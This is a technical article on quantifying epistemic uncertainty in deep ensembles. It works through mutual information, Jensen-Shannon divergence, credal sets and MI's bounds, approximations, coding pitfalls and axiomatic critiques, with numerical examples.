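# Measuring epistemic uncertainty in deep ensembles: mutual information, Hartley-type measures and ensemble size

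## What an ensemble's predictions say about uncertainty

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random seeds, whose predictions are averaged. In classification, each network, or *member*, assigns a probability to each possible label for an input such as a photograph. The members' probabilities are nearly the same on many inputs but differ widely on others, and researchers use this spread to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. Several formulas measure the spread, but they rest on different assumptions and can rank the same inputs differently.

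Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over a network's weights and are harder to train. Practitioners already used ensembles to improve accuracy, but the three knew of no earlier work that had tested them as a source of uncertainty estimates. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), who present a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods in *probly*, still call deep ensembles the standard baseline and found them consistently among the best methods across the tasks they tested.

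### From M networks to M points

Each member of a deep ensemble trains on the whole dataset, starting from its own random weights and going through the examples in its own shuffled order. The members never interact, so they can train in parallel. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, such as the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. With a proper scoring rule, a network gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five members and added an optional step, extra training on inputs nudged in the direction that raises the loss. They also tried bagging, which gives each member its own resample of the data, and got worse results. One likely reason is that a resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks typically do better with more data.

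Ensembles still commonly have five members (M = 5). In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note that the computing resources required grow in proportion to M and that the benefit of adding members diminishes beyond about five. They also cite Fort and colleagues' explanation of why a new random seed is enough to produce a different network. The loss of a large network has many low regions in weight space, separated by high barriers, and training from a new starting point tends to end in a different region.

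For one input, an ensemble with M members and K classes returns M probability vectors $p_1, \dots, p_M$. Each vector holds K numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The ensemble's own prediction is their plain average,

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m,$$

and its answer is the class with the highest average probability. Averaging discards the arrangement of the M vectors, so a measure of spread has to work on the vectors themselves.

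Each member's prediction can be seen as a point in the *probability simplex*, the set of all probability vectors over K classes. With K = 2 the simplex is a line segment, because the probability of one class fixes the probability of the other. Each end represents certainty of one class, and the midpoint represents 50/50. With K = 3 it is a filled triangle with one class at each corner. The midpoint of a side splits the probability evenly between two classes and rules out the third, and the centre of the triangle gives each class one third. An ensemble of M members then produces M points in the triangle, which may cluster near a corner, cluster near the centre, or scatter. With ten classes the simplex has nine dimensions and can't be drawn, but distances and averages work in the same way.

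### Two inputs with the same average

Suppose a two-class ensemble has an even number of members. At one input, every member predicts 50/50. At another, half of the members predict 99/1 and the other half predict 1/99. The averaged prediction is 50/50 at both inputs. On the line segment, the dots for the first input are all at the midpoint, while those for the second are in two piles near opposite ends.

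A natural interpretation of the 50/50 input is that the outcome is close to a coin toss and all the networks have learned this. This kind of uncertainty is called *aleatoric*. It comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more training data would not remove it. At the split input, each network is nearly sure of its answer, yet at least half of them must be badly wrong about the probabilities. That is a sign of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true class probabilities and which more data or a better model could reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: Will this coin land on its head or its tail? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili may well give even odds on both, but a dictionary settles only the second.

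A single probability cannot distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. If its bias is completely unknown and every bias from 0 to 1 is treated as equally probable, the average probability of heads is 1/2, the same as for a coin known to be fair. This limit also applies to a single neural network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* that its probability vector describes only aleatoric uncertainty, because it assumes the network has learned the relation between inputs and labels correctly. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) similarly argues that committing to one estimate treats it as the truth.

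The usual argument for using an ensemble's spread to measure epistemic uncertainty depends on where the training data lie. A deep network is flexible enough to draw almost any boundary between two classes. All members have to fit the same labels where examples are plentiful, but where there are none, the boundary could run nearly anywhere, and members trained from different seeds may put it in different places. This is only a reason to expect spread to correlate with ignorance. Nothing in the training procedure ensures that the members differ by the right amount, and nobody can check the amount directly because no dataset records the true epistemic uncertainty of its inputs.

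Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when the data have only one feature, so that some inputs are truly ambiguous, but separate when a second feature is added. The ambiguity is aleatoric for a model with one feature, while a model with both can learn to resolve it, though it usually needs more data. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split of predictive entropy into the two parts a modelling convention. That seems right, and in practice it means that "aleatoric" in an ensemble's output refers to uncertainty that is irreducible for this kind of network with these input features.

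Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into *model uncertainty*, which is doubt about whether the chosen type of model can represent the truth, and *approximation uncertainty*, which is doubt about which model of that type is best. All members of a deep ensemble share one design, so the spread of their predictions can reflect only approximation uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider the omission of model uncertainty minor for deep networks, because such flexible models can represent nearly anything. They add that this argument doesn't address other assumptions, such as the assumption that the data keep coming from the same source.

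### Entropy

*Entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced, measures how unpredictable a draw from one probability distribution is. For a vector $p$ with entries $p(1), \dots, p(K)$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k)\,\log_2 p(k),$$

where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. For the vector (0.99, 0.01) the sum is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.644, or about 0.08 bits, so the outcome is almost a foregone conclusion. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. It is highest, at $\log_2 K$ bits, when all classes are equally probable, which makes one bit the ceiling for two classes.

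The averaged prediction has an entropy of exactly one bit at both the 50/50 input and the split input. Entropy depends on how peaked a single distribution is, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that it therefore matches aleatoric uncertainty more closely than epistemic uncertainty. Entropy can still help measure the spread of the members' predictions if the calculation also uses their separate vectors.

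### Weights or a set

There are two established ways to turn the M dots into a mathematical object that a measure can take as its input.

One way to represent an ensemble's uncertainty is to give each of its M members' predictions probability 1/M. The result is a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over probability vectors. The Bayesian interpretation treats the ensemble as a few samples from a posterior distribution over possible models. Bayesian learning obtains this posterior by updating a prior distribution with the data, then averages predictions over it. Wang and colleagues point out that the equal weights apply to the M predictions, not to the networks that produced them.

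The other way is to drop the weights and treat the dots as marking out a *credal set*, a convex set of probability vectors that all count as possible. "Convex" means that every weighted average of two vectors in the set is also in the set. In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) describe the randomness within each vector as aleatoric uncertainty and the extent of the set as epistemic uncertainty. The idea is older than deep ensembles. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) cites classifiers of this type from 2001 and notes a recent revival of interest.

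An example with three members and three classes is small enough to work through by hand:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Member 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Every member gives class 1 the highest probability, though member 3 gives class 3 the same probability. As a second-order distribution, this output is three dots with weight 1/3 each. As a credal set it can take two forms, which *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares. The *convex hull* is the set of all weighted averages of the members' vectors, here the triangle with the three dots as its corners. The *interval set* contains every probability vector that stays between the members' lowest and highest values for each class (0.4 to 0.7 for class 1, 0.2 to 0.4 for class 2, 0.1 to 0.4 for class 3). Here it has four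 corners: the three dots and the vector (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). That vector is not a weighted average of the members' vectors, because a probability of 0.4 for class 2 would need all the weight on member 2, which gives class 1 a probability of 0.5. With two classes the hull and the interval set are the same segment. With more classes the interval set always contains the hull and is often larger. Its advantage is that two numbers per class describe it, however many members there are.

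The choice between weighting the members' predictions and representing them as a credal set matters most when the members split unevenly. Suppose four of five members give the first class a probability of 0.99 and the fifth gives it 0.01. With equal weights, the average probability is about 0.79. The credal set runs from 0.01 to 0.99, as it would if the members had split evenly.

Which measures apply depends on whether the ensemble is read as a weighted distribution or as a set of predictions. Mutual information, the most common score for ensembles, compares the averaged prediction with the separate ones, and averaging requires weights. The generalised Hartley measure needs only the lowest and highest probability that the set allows for each group of classes, so weights are irrelevant to it. Users who choose one of these measures therefore also choose a reading of the ensemble, even if they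 don't intend to.

Neither reading follows from how the networks were trained, and each requires something that a few random seeds cannot fully provide. Equal weights make sense if the members resemble draws from a posterior. Wilson and Izmailov defend this view, treating deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian averaging over several distinct solutions. Pearce and colleagues showed that pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior brings the ensemble closer to posterior inference. But standard ensemble training does not include this step, and Gillis and Trappenberg judge that it lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods.

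The argument for sets is that they can express ignorance by their size, with a larger set meaning less knowledge. A set can admit another candidate without taking weight from those already in it, whereas probabilities must add up to one, so giving more weight to one candidate takes weight from the others. However, an ensemble's credal set excludes every probability vector beyond the members' range only because a few training runs did not land there. Likelihood-based methods set the boundary more explicitly, by keeping every model that fits the training data at least a fraction α as well as the best-fitting model does. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, the resulting intervals shrink from the whole simplex when α is near zero to the best model's prediction alone when α is one. The convex hull of an ensemble has no such parameter, and its size depends on which seeds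 the user drew and how many.

### One number per input

The scores that follow from either reading are *pointwise*. A pointwise measure computes one number for an input from the M vectors at that input, without a label or any other data. Accuracy and calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) are properties of a classifier over a whole test set. Hüllermeier and Waegeman motivate pointwise measures with the example of a patient, who cares about the reliability of her own test result and gets little help from the test's average reliability. Because a pointwise measure uses only the M vectors, two inputs with the same vectors get the same score, even if one closely resembles thousands of training examples and the other resembles none.

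Users base several kinds of decision on these scores. In *selective prediction*, the classifier declines the inputs with the highest scores and leaves them to a person. In *out-of-distribution detection*, a high score flags an input as unlike the training data. In *active learning*, the scores determine which unlabelled examples human annotators label next. If the system must always answer and cannot learn more, the source of its uncertainty may not matter.

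In active learning experiments on two tabular datasets, Hofman and colleagues found that selecting examples by total uncertainty consistently worked better than selecting them by its epistemic part, even though epistemic scores are meant to identify the ignorance that new labels could remove. They started from 1,000 labelled examples and added 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. Most uncertainty methods failed to beat an ordinary network that received randomly chosen examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, deep ensembles did beat the ordinary network. The ensemble was already competitive when the new examples were chosen at random, so most of its advantage came from being a better classifier. Hofman and colleagues suspect that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where extra labels are useful. They also allow that current estimates of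 epistemic uncertainty may be at fault, and that better estimates might yet justify the usual advice to select examples by epistemic uncertainty.

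## Computing mutual information from the members' predictions

Averaging probability vectors that differ gives a flatter vector, so the entropy of the average is higher than the members' average entropy. *Mutual information* (MI) is the difference between the two. MI is zero if every member predicts 50/50, but about 0.92 bits if half predict 99/1 and half predict 1/99, even though the average prediction is 50/50 in both cases. In the second case, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each member's prediction has an entropy of about 0.08 bits.

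### From M vectors to one number

The calculation for one input has three steps:

1. Average the M probability vectors class by class to get $\bar p$.
2. Compute the entropy of that average, $H(\bar p)$.
3. Compute the entropy of each member's own vector, take the mean of these M numbers, and subtract it from $H(\bar p)$.

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Papers that use this score usually call $H(\bar p)$ the total uncertainty and the members' mean entropy the aleatoric part, which leaves MI as the epistemic part. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) describe the formula as a finite-sample approximation to an integral over a second-order distribution. They call the approximation rather coarse for the five to ten members that most deep ensembles have. It is also biased with so few members.

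For the example with three members and three classes, the numbers are:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.157 | 0.092 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.361 | 0.087 |
| Member 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.522 | 0.151 |
| Average | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.200 | 1.457 | |

The members' entropies have a mean of 1.347 bits, so MI is 1.457 − 1.347 = 0.110 bits.

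The last column gives a second route to the same number. It contains the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of each member's vector from the average. For two probability vectors $p$ and $q$ over the same classes, the KL divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k)\,\log_2\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}.$$

The divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ and $D(q\,\|\,p)$ generally differ, so the divergence isn't a distance in the everyday sense. It is infinite if $q$ assigns zero probability to a class that has positive probability under $p$. An ensemble's average assigns zero probability to a class only if every member does, so each member's divergence from the average is finite.

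The mean of the three divergences is 0.110 bits, the same as MI. To see why they always match, split the logarithm of the ratio into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} D(p_m\,\|\,\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_m(k)\log_2 p_m(k) \;-\; \sum_{k}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(k)\Big)\log_2 \bar p(k).$$

The double sum is the negative of the members' mean entropy. The bracket is $\bar p(k)$, so the remaining term, with its minus sign, is $H(\bar p)$. The divergences also show how much each member contributes to the score, with member 3 accounting for 46% here.

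In information theory, this mean divergence is called the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* of the M vectors. Nielsen (2021), in *Jensen-Shannon divergence and diversity index*, traces the name to a 1991 paper by Lin and the quantity to Sibson, who called it the "information radius" in 1969. Sibson looked for the distribution $c$ that minimizes the mean KL divergence $D(p_m\,\|\,c)$ over a set of distributions $p_m$. That distribution is the average $\bar p$, because for any $c$ the mean of $D(p_m\,\|\,c)$ equals MI plus $D(\bar p\,\|\,c)$, and the second term is zero only when $c = \bar p$.

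In the original deep ensembles paper, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement as the sum of the members' KL divergences from the average prediction, which is M times MI (0.330 bits in the example). They used it to find the images on which their networks agreed most and least. When networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters, they agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

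### What a label would reveal about the members

The name "mutual information" refers to a relation between two unknowns, the label and which model is right. Suppose that one of the three members in the example has the true probabilities, and that each is equally likely to be that member. The entropy over which member is right is then $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits. Someone who observes the label can use Bayes' rule to update each member's probability of being right, multiplying it by the probability that the member gave to the observed label and rescaling so that the three results add up to 1.

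| Observed label | Its probability | Members' probabilities afterwards | Drop in entropy (bits) | Probability × drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.533 | 0.44, 0.31, 0.25 | 0.039 | 0.0207 |
| Class 2 | 0.267 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.085 | 0.0227 |
| Class 3 | 0.200 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.333 | 0.0667 |

The last column adds up to 0.110 bits, which is MI again. MI is therefore how much we expect the label to reduce uncertainty about which member is right. At this input, the expected reduction is only 7%. Class 3 is the least probable label but would be by far the most informative, because member 3 gives it four times the probability that the others do.

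Mutual information is computed between the label and a second unknown, which for Bayesian networks is the full set of weights. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains that for a deep ensemble this second unknown reduces to the index of the member, a formulation he credits to Beluch and colleagues (2018). This interpretation assumes that one of the members is right. If all of them are wrong in the same way, observing a label can't reveal the error, because the update doesn't favor any member over the others.

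How much this matters is open to argument. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) treats MI as a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified. Kirsch requires only that the training procedure respond to new data roughly as Bayesian updating would, and he cites evidence that many machine learning methods do. This condition is more realistic for a deep ensemble, whose members come from random seeds. However, it supports MI more as a guide to what new data would change than as a measure of the ensemble's total epistemic uncertainty.

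### From choosing labels to scoring predictions

MI was first used in machine learning to choose training data. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to label whichever example would most reduce the entropy of the posterior distribution over a model's parameters. They cite earlier work on this idea by Lindley (1956) and MacKay (1992). Calculating the reduction directly takes a lot of computation, because it requires a new posterior for every candidate example and every label the example might receive, and then the entropy of each posterior over a great many parameters.

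Houlsby and colleagues avoided this by using the symmetry of MI. The label gives as much information about the parameters as the parameters give about the label, so MI can be computed from entropies over the labels, which are short sums, using only the current posterior. The resulting rule picks examples on which the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual parameter settings give confident predictions. They named it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

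Comparing BALD with two older methods shows what the subtraction adds. Maximum entropy sampling uses $H(\bar p)$ alone and can keep requesting labels in regions where the outcomes are just noisy. In query by committee, sampled models vote and the learner requests a label for the point with the most even vote, which ignores how confident each model is. Houlsby and colleagues built a dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, and both methods did poorly on it. Across all their classification datasets, every other method needed more labelled examples on average than BALD to reach the same accuracy. However, the next-best method needed a median of only 1.4 extra examples, and maximum entropy sampling did as well as BALD on several real datasets, probably because they contained little noise. These experiments used Gaussian processes rather than neural networks.

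In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017, published at a conference in 2018), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues divided the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks that predict continuous quantities. They took the entropy of the prediction as the total uncertainty, the expected entropy with fixed weights as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part. They showed that this difference is the quantity that active learning maximises. In a toy problem where the noise varied across the inputs, the difference was high where training data were scarce, while total entropy did not identify those regions. They also used the split to choose control policies, with separate allowances for noise and for errors in the model.

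A year later, *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) used MI to flag adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. An image halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high predictive entropy, so a detector based on entropy would wrongly flag it. Its MI should be low because the models make similar predictions, each split between the two digits.

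Wimmer and colleagues point out that Houlsby and colleagues wanted to reduce uncertainty about the parameters, while later users read the same number as uncertainty about the outcome. The symmetry of MI allows both readings mathematically, but the two uses have different requirements. Active learning needs only a ranking of candidates, and a bad choice wastes one label. A classifier that declines uncertain inputs needs a threshold, and often nobody learns the true label of the inputs it accepts. MI also lacks some properties that Wimmer and colleagues expect of any measure of epistemic uncertainty.

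*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), an example of the newer use, computes MI from five networks to decide when to withhold an automatic assessment of an ultrasound image. It first calibrates each network's probabilities, so the score reflects the disagreement that remains after calibration. It describes MI as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, a modest claim that the derivation supports.

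### The smallest and largest possible scores

Since no KL divergence is negative, MI can't be negative either. It is zero only if every member's vector equals the average, which means all members give identical predictions, though these may be wrong.

There are two upper limits. MI can't exceed $H(\bar p)$, because the formula subtracts something non-negative from it, and the entropy of K classes is at most $\log_2 K$. The other limit comes from the number of members. Each member contributes a share of 1/M to the average, so $\bar p(k)$ is at least $p_m(k)/M$, and the ratio $p_m(k)/\bar p(k)$ is at most M. Each KL divergence is then at most $\log_2 M$, and so is their mean. Together,

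$$0 \le \mathrm{MI} \le \log_2 \min(M, K).$$

If the ensemble has no more members than classes, mutual information reaches its limit when no two members give positive probability to the same class. *Multiscalarity in Socio-Spatial Segregation* (2025), which uses the same divergence to study segregation, derives this maximum for unequal weights too, where it equals the entropy of the weights. If there are more members than classes, mutual information reaches $\log_2 K$ only when every member is certain and the members divide evenly among the classes. All the predictions are then at the corners of the simplex. *JUCAL* (2026) mentions the objection that predictions spread uniformly over the simplex should arguably score highest instead.

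Five members can't split equally between two classes, so their MI can reach only 0.971 bits, with a three-to-two split, instead of 1 bit. With 1,000 classes, the MI of five members can be at most 2.32 bits, although the entropy of their average prediction can be almost 10 bits. When total uncertainty is high but MI is low, the size of the ensemble may therefore be part of the reason.

For a single input, $H(\bar p)$ is often the tighter limit on MI. If the averaged prediction for two classes is 99/1, MI is at most 0.08 bits, whatever the individual members predict. Smith and Gal point out that an attacker who alters an input until the averaged prediction is confident also forces MI to be low.

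### When the members nearly agree

If the members' vectors lie close together, a simpler formula approximates MI and shows what drives it. Entropy is a sum with one term per class, $-p \ln p$ in natural logarithms, and the second derivative of that term is $-1/p$. Expand each member's term around the average probability $\bar p(k)$. The first-order parts cancel, because deviations from an average add up to zero. The second-order parts leave half the variance times the curvature:

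$$\mathrm{MI} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(k)]}{\bar p(k)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}[p(k)]$ is the mean squared deviation of the members' probabilities for class $k$. The result is in *nats*, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. One nat is 1.443 bits. In the three-member example, the formula gives 0.081 nats, or 0.117 bits. This is about 7% above the exact value of 0.110 bits, even though the members' probability vectors aren't very close.

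The division by $\bar p(k)$ means that the same spread counts for more when a class is improbable. With two classes, the two terms combine into $\mathrm{Var}/(2\bar p(1-\bar p))$, where $\bar p$ is now the average probability of one class. This is smallest at one half and grows towards either end. The table shows two members whose probabilities for class 1 always differ by 0.10:

| Probabilities for class 1 | Exact MI (bits) | Approximation (bits) |
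|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.0209 | 0.0200 |
| 0.01 and 0.11 | 0.0371 | 0.0320 |
| 0.00 and 0.10 | 0.0519 | 0.0380 |

MI is five times as high for 0.01 and 0.11 as for 0.45 and 0.55, and by symmetry the same holds for 0.89 and 0.99. What a label would reveal explains the difference. If the members say 0.45 and 0.55, either label changes the odds between them only to 11 to 9. If they say 0.01 and 0.11, an observation of class 1 favours the second member by 11 to 1. Such an observation is rare, but it is informative enough to raise the average. (The weighting by $1/\bar p$ is the one that Fisher information uses for small changes in a distribution.)

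Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, use the terms of the approximation as separate scores for each class. They argue that plain variance almost disappears for rare classes because it can't exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. A class with an average probability of 0.01 therefore has a variance of at most about 0.01, however much the members disagree. In the three-member example, class 1 has nearly twice the variance of class 2 (0.0156 against 0.0089), but class 2 contributes slightly more to MI.

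The per-class scores are useful when some errors are worse than others. Toure and Stephens tested them on retinal photographs covering four grades of diabetic eye disease, two of which need treatment. They deferred cases according to the contribution of those two grades, then measured how many of the remaining serious cases the classifier mistook for safe ones. This risk was 34.7% lower than with ordinary MI over the range of deferral rates. The model was a Bayesian neural network with 30 weight samples, so a five-member ensemble may not show the same gain.

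The approximation is least accurate for improbable classes, as the bottom row of the table shows, and dividing by $\bar p(k)$ gives these classes more weight. Toure and Stephens recommend a check based on the next term of the expansion. For each class, they divide the absolute value of the mean cubed deviation by three times the product of the average probability and the variance. They distrust the approximation when this ratio is above 0.3, a practical threshold that they say depends on the task. In the three-member example, the largest ratio is 0.17, for class 3.

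Smith and Gal had earlier expanded the logarithm more crudely and obtained the sum of the variances without the division. This helps explain why variance often works as a substitute for MI, but the sum isn't accurate enough to replace MI. For the three-member example, it gives 0.044 nats, while the exact value is 0.076. Toure and Stephens compute the variance by dividing by one less than the number of samples. Compared with dividing by the full number, this changes little with 30 samples but raises the approximation by a quarter with five members.

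### Errors in practice

The formula takes only a few lines of code, but most mistakes in it, such as confusing the units, produce plausible numbers. The thyroid study uses natural logarithms, while Wimmer and colleagues take base 2 as typical. The three-member input has a mutual information of 0.110 bits, or 0.076 nats, so it would exceed a threshold of 0.1 in bits but not in nats. The error is larger if the units are mixed within the formula. With $H(\bar p)$ in bits and the members' entropies in nats, the result is 0.523, nearly five times the correct 0.110 bits.

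A small example with a known answer shows whether code returns the Jensen-Shannon divergence or its square root. *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, in the documentation of the information theory library dit, uses two distributions: one is half red and half blue, and the other is half blue and half green. Their average has an entropy of 1.5 bits and each distribution has 1 bit, so the divergence is 0.5 bits, or 0.347 nats. A result of 0.707 would mean that the code returns the square root. Some programmers prefer the square root because, as Nielsen notes, it is a true distance between two distributions.

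A subtler mistake is to average the networks' *logits*, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues average probabilities, but *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) describes a deep ensemble as a set of networks whose logits are averaged. Averaging logits can be a good choice when the aim is the best answer. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), which combines networks for different types of input, averaging logits gave the highest accuracy on one dataset at every ensemble size from two to eight, and averaging uncalibrated probabilities gave the lowest.

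MI, though, requires averaging the members' probabilities. Averaging their logits produces a rescaled geometric mean of the probabilities, and the proof that MI is never negative doesn't apply to that mean. Suppose one member predicts 50/50 and another 99/1. The average of their probabilities is 0.745 for the first class, and MI is 0.279 bits. The average of their logits corresponds to a probability of 0.909, whose entropy is lower than the members' mean entropy, so the formula returns −0.100. In the three-member example the mistake is harder to notice because the result is still positive, at 0.069 instead of 0.110. An ensemble can use averaged logits for its answer and averaged probabilities for its MI, provided the code keeps the two separate.

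Rounding can also distort MI on easy inputs, where the members nearly agree and MI is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers. If two members give a class 0.4999 and 0.5001, MI is about 0.00000003 bits. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about twice that far apart, so the subtraction returns zero or a rounding error, which can be negative. Half precision has steps of about 0.001 between 1 and 2, so it can erase differences that matter for ranking. A tiny negative score is a harmless rounding error, but a score like −0.1 means the code is wrong.

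The simplest remedy is to convert the logits to double precision before applying the softmax and keep all later calculations in double precision. Very small probabilities can also cause errors, since a computer may round them to zero and then fail to compute the logarithm. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) avoids this kind of instability by combining the members' predictions as log probabilities. The code should also set the entropy term of a zero-probability class to zero, because otherwise it multiplies zero by minus infinity and returns no valid number.

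## Where mutual information departs from lack of knowledge

Mutual information (MI) can be higher for a person who knows more. For example, two people each have to judge how probable the first of two classes is. One has no idea and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which gives an MI of 0.28 bits. The other knows that the outcome at this input never varies, so the probability is either 0 or 1, but has no idea which. This second person's MI is 1 bit, the maximum.

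Wimmer and colleagues based their criticism of MI on cases like this one. They listed six properties that measures of uncertainty should have and argued that MI lacks three of them. They are right about two, but the third claim is a mathematical error. Four of the five authors have since corrected it, though at least one later paper still repeats the error.

### The six properties

The properties apply to a second-order distribution, which for an ensemble puts weight 1/M on each member's prediction.

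| Property | Requirement | Result for MI |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | No measure is ever negative. | Holds |
| A1 | Epistemic uncertainty is zero if all the weight is on one probability vector. | Holds |
| A2 | Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest if the weight is uniform over the whole simplex. | Fails |
| A3 | Spreading the weight out around the same average doesn't lower epistemic or total uncertainty (weak version), or raises both (strict version). | Holds, even in the strict version |
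| A4 | Moving the whole distribution towards the centre of the simplex, with its shape unchanged, doesn't lower aleatoric or total uncertainty (weak version), or raises both (strict version). | Doesn't apply to MI |
| A5 | Moving the whole distribution, with its shape unchanged, leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged. | Fails |

MI satisfies A0 and A1 because it is an average of KL divergences. A4 applies to the other two terms of the decomposition. The entropy of the averaged prediction satisfies it, but the members' mean entropy can violate it. Suppose one of five members gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.01 and the other four give it 0.70. Lowering all five probabilities by 0.01 moves their average from 0.562 to 0.552, closer to 0.5, yet the mean entropy falls from 0.721 to 0.715 bits. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and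 colleagues (2024) accordingly claim A4 only for total uncertainty when they use entropy. Their measure scores each class against the rest and sums the scores, which for two classes doubles the usual values.

### Ignorance scores lower than conflict

For the person with no idea, the averaged prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Single predictions have an average entropy of 0.72 bits over all probabilities from 0 to 1, so MI is 0.28 bits. For the person who has narrowed the probability to 0 or 1, the averaged prediction is also 50/50, but each candidate has zero entropy, so MI is 1 bit.

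Something similar happens in a five-member ensemble. If the members give the first class probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, they cover the range from 0 to 1 about as evenly as five numbers can. MI is then 0.26 bits, far below the 0.97 bits it reaches when three members give a probability of 0 and the other two give 1, or the reverse.

With more classes the gap widens. For weight spread uniformly over the simplex of K classes, the mean entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K nats, so

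$$\mathrm{MI} = \ln K - \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

When the predictions are uniform over the simplex, mutual information (MI) is 28% of its maximum with two classes and 16% with ten (0.54 of 3.32 bits). It never exceeds 0.61 bits, however many classes there are. A threshold set at half of the maximum MI will therefore never flag such an input.

Wimmer and colleagues accept the arithmetic. In the 0-or-1 case, a single label shows which candidate is right, so MI should be at its maximum. Under the uniform distribution, a label shifts belief only moderately, and much of the weight is on predictions close to the average. They conclude that MI measures divergence or conflict between hypotheses, whereas people usually understand epistemic uncertainty as ignorance. They also object that total uncertainty, the entropy of the average, is 1 bit for both people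 and would be for any distribution symmetric around 50/50, however narrow.

### Spreading the predictions apart

Proposition 4 in the paper mistakenly claims that MI violates A3. A *mean-preserving spread* adds random noise that averages to zero to each prediction. For example, suppose two members give the first class probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Replacing the 0.4 member with members at 0.3 and 0.5, and the 0.6 member with members at 0.5 and 0.7, makes four members with the same average. MI rises from 0.029 to 0.059 bits.

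MI has to rise because entropy is strictly concave, meaning that its graph curves downwards everywhere. By Jensen's inequality, the average entropy of several different predictions is lower than the entropy of their average. Replacing one prediction with several that average to it therefore lowers the mean entropy but leaves the entropy of the overall average unchanged. MI is the entropy of the overall average minus the mean entropy, so it increases. This holds for any number of classes.

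Wimmer and colleagues illustrated their proposition by moving from an even split between 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. The averages are 0.70 and 0.50, so the move isn't a mean-preserving spread. MI also increases, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits, so the example wouldn't violate A3 even if the averages matched. The example seems to rest on the intuition that uncertainty should grow as more hypotheses become plausible. That intuition is reasonable, but it differs from A3, which concerns mean-preserving spreads. For instance, going from an even split between 0 and 1 to the uniform distribution adds many hypotheses but moves probability towards the mean.

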